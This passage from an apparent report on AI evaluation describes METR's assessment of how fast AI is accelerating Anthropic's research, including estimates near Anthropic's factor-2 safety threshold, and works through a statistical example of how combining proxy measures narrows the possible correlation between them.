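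### Measuring the pace of research

Evaluators can assess some risks more directly. To find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than testing models on research tasks and inferring the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

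METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

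This approach avoids having to infer faster research from a model's score on research tasks. But the index is still built from benchmarks, and faster progress on them might not mean equally fast progress on less clearly defined work. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, which nobody can check by repeating the year without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

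A benchmark score is still better evidence of how much AI helps employees than their own estimates. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reasons included the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of judging how much AI helps. Some developers, for example, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

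Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public argument therefore centres on the capability index, while METR implies that it has a stronger case it can't publish. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

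Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the public estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that capability jumped once and did not grow faster afterwards.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

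An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had far better access than evaluators usually have, but it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

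### Several proxies at once

Developers and governments have to make decisions before all the trials are finished, and without proxies they would have less information. Righetti, who calls trials perhaps "first among equals", wants policymakers to consider the whole range of evidence. Combining proxies can also narrow the mathematical range if they measure different things.

Suppose that question scores (X) and novice success (Z) each correlate at 0.6 with troubleshooting ability (Y). From these two links alone, the correlation between X and Z could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Now add a fourth quantity, W, which is how clearly a model explains things to beginners. It also correlates at 0.6 with both X and Z, but is uncorrelated with Y. On the common scale used earlier, with E and F as the remainders:

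X = 0.6Y + 0.6W + E

Z = 0.6Y + 0.6W + F

Each remainder has an average square of 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. If p is the correlation between the remainders, the correlation between X and Z is:

c = 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28p

Since p is between −1 and 1, c must be between 0.44 and 1. If all the correlations are exact and describe the same models, Y and W together guarantee a fairly strong positive correlation, although neither alone could guarantee even a weak one.

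The benefit shrinks quickly if Y and W overlap:

| Correlation between Y and W | Possible correlation between X and Z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 to 1 |
| 0.73 | −0.17 to 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.24 to 1 |

A correlation of 0.73 is typical for two capability benchmarks, so adding another capability benchmark would help little. An evaluator would learn more from a measure that captures something the first proxy misses, even if the result is unwelcome. If W were still uncorrelated with Y but correlated with novice success at −0.6, the correlation between question scores and novice success would lie between −0.28 and 0.28. The evaluator would then know that question scores were at best a weak guide to novice success.
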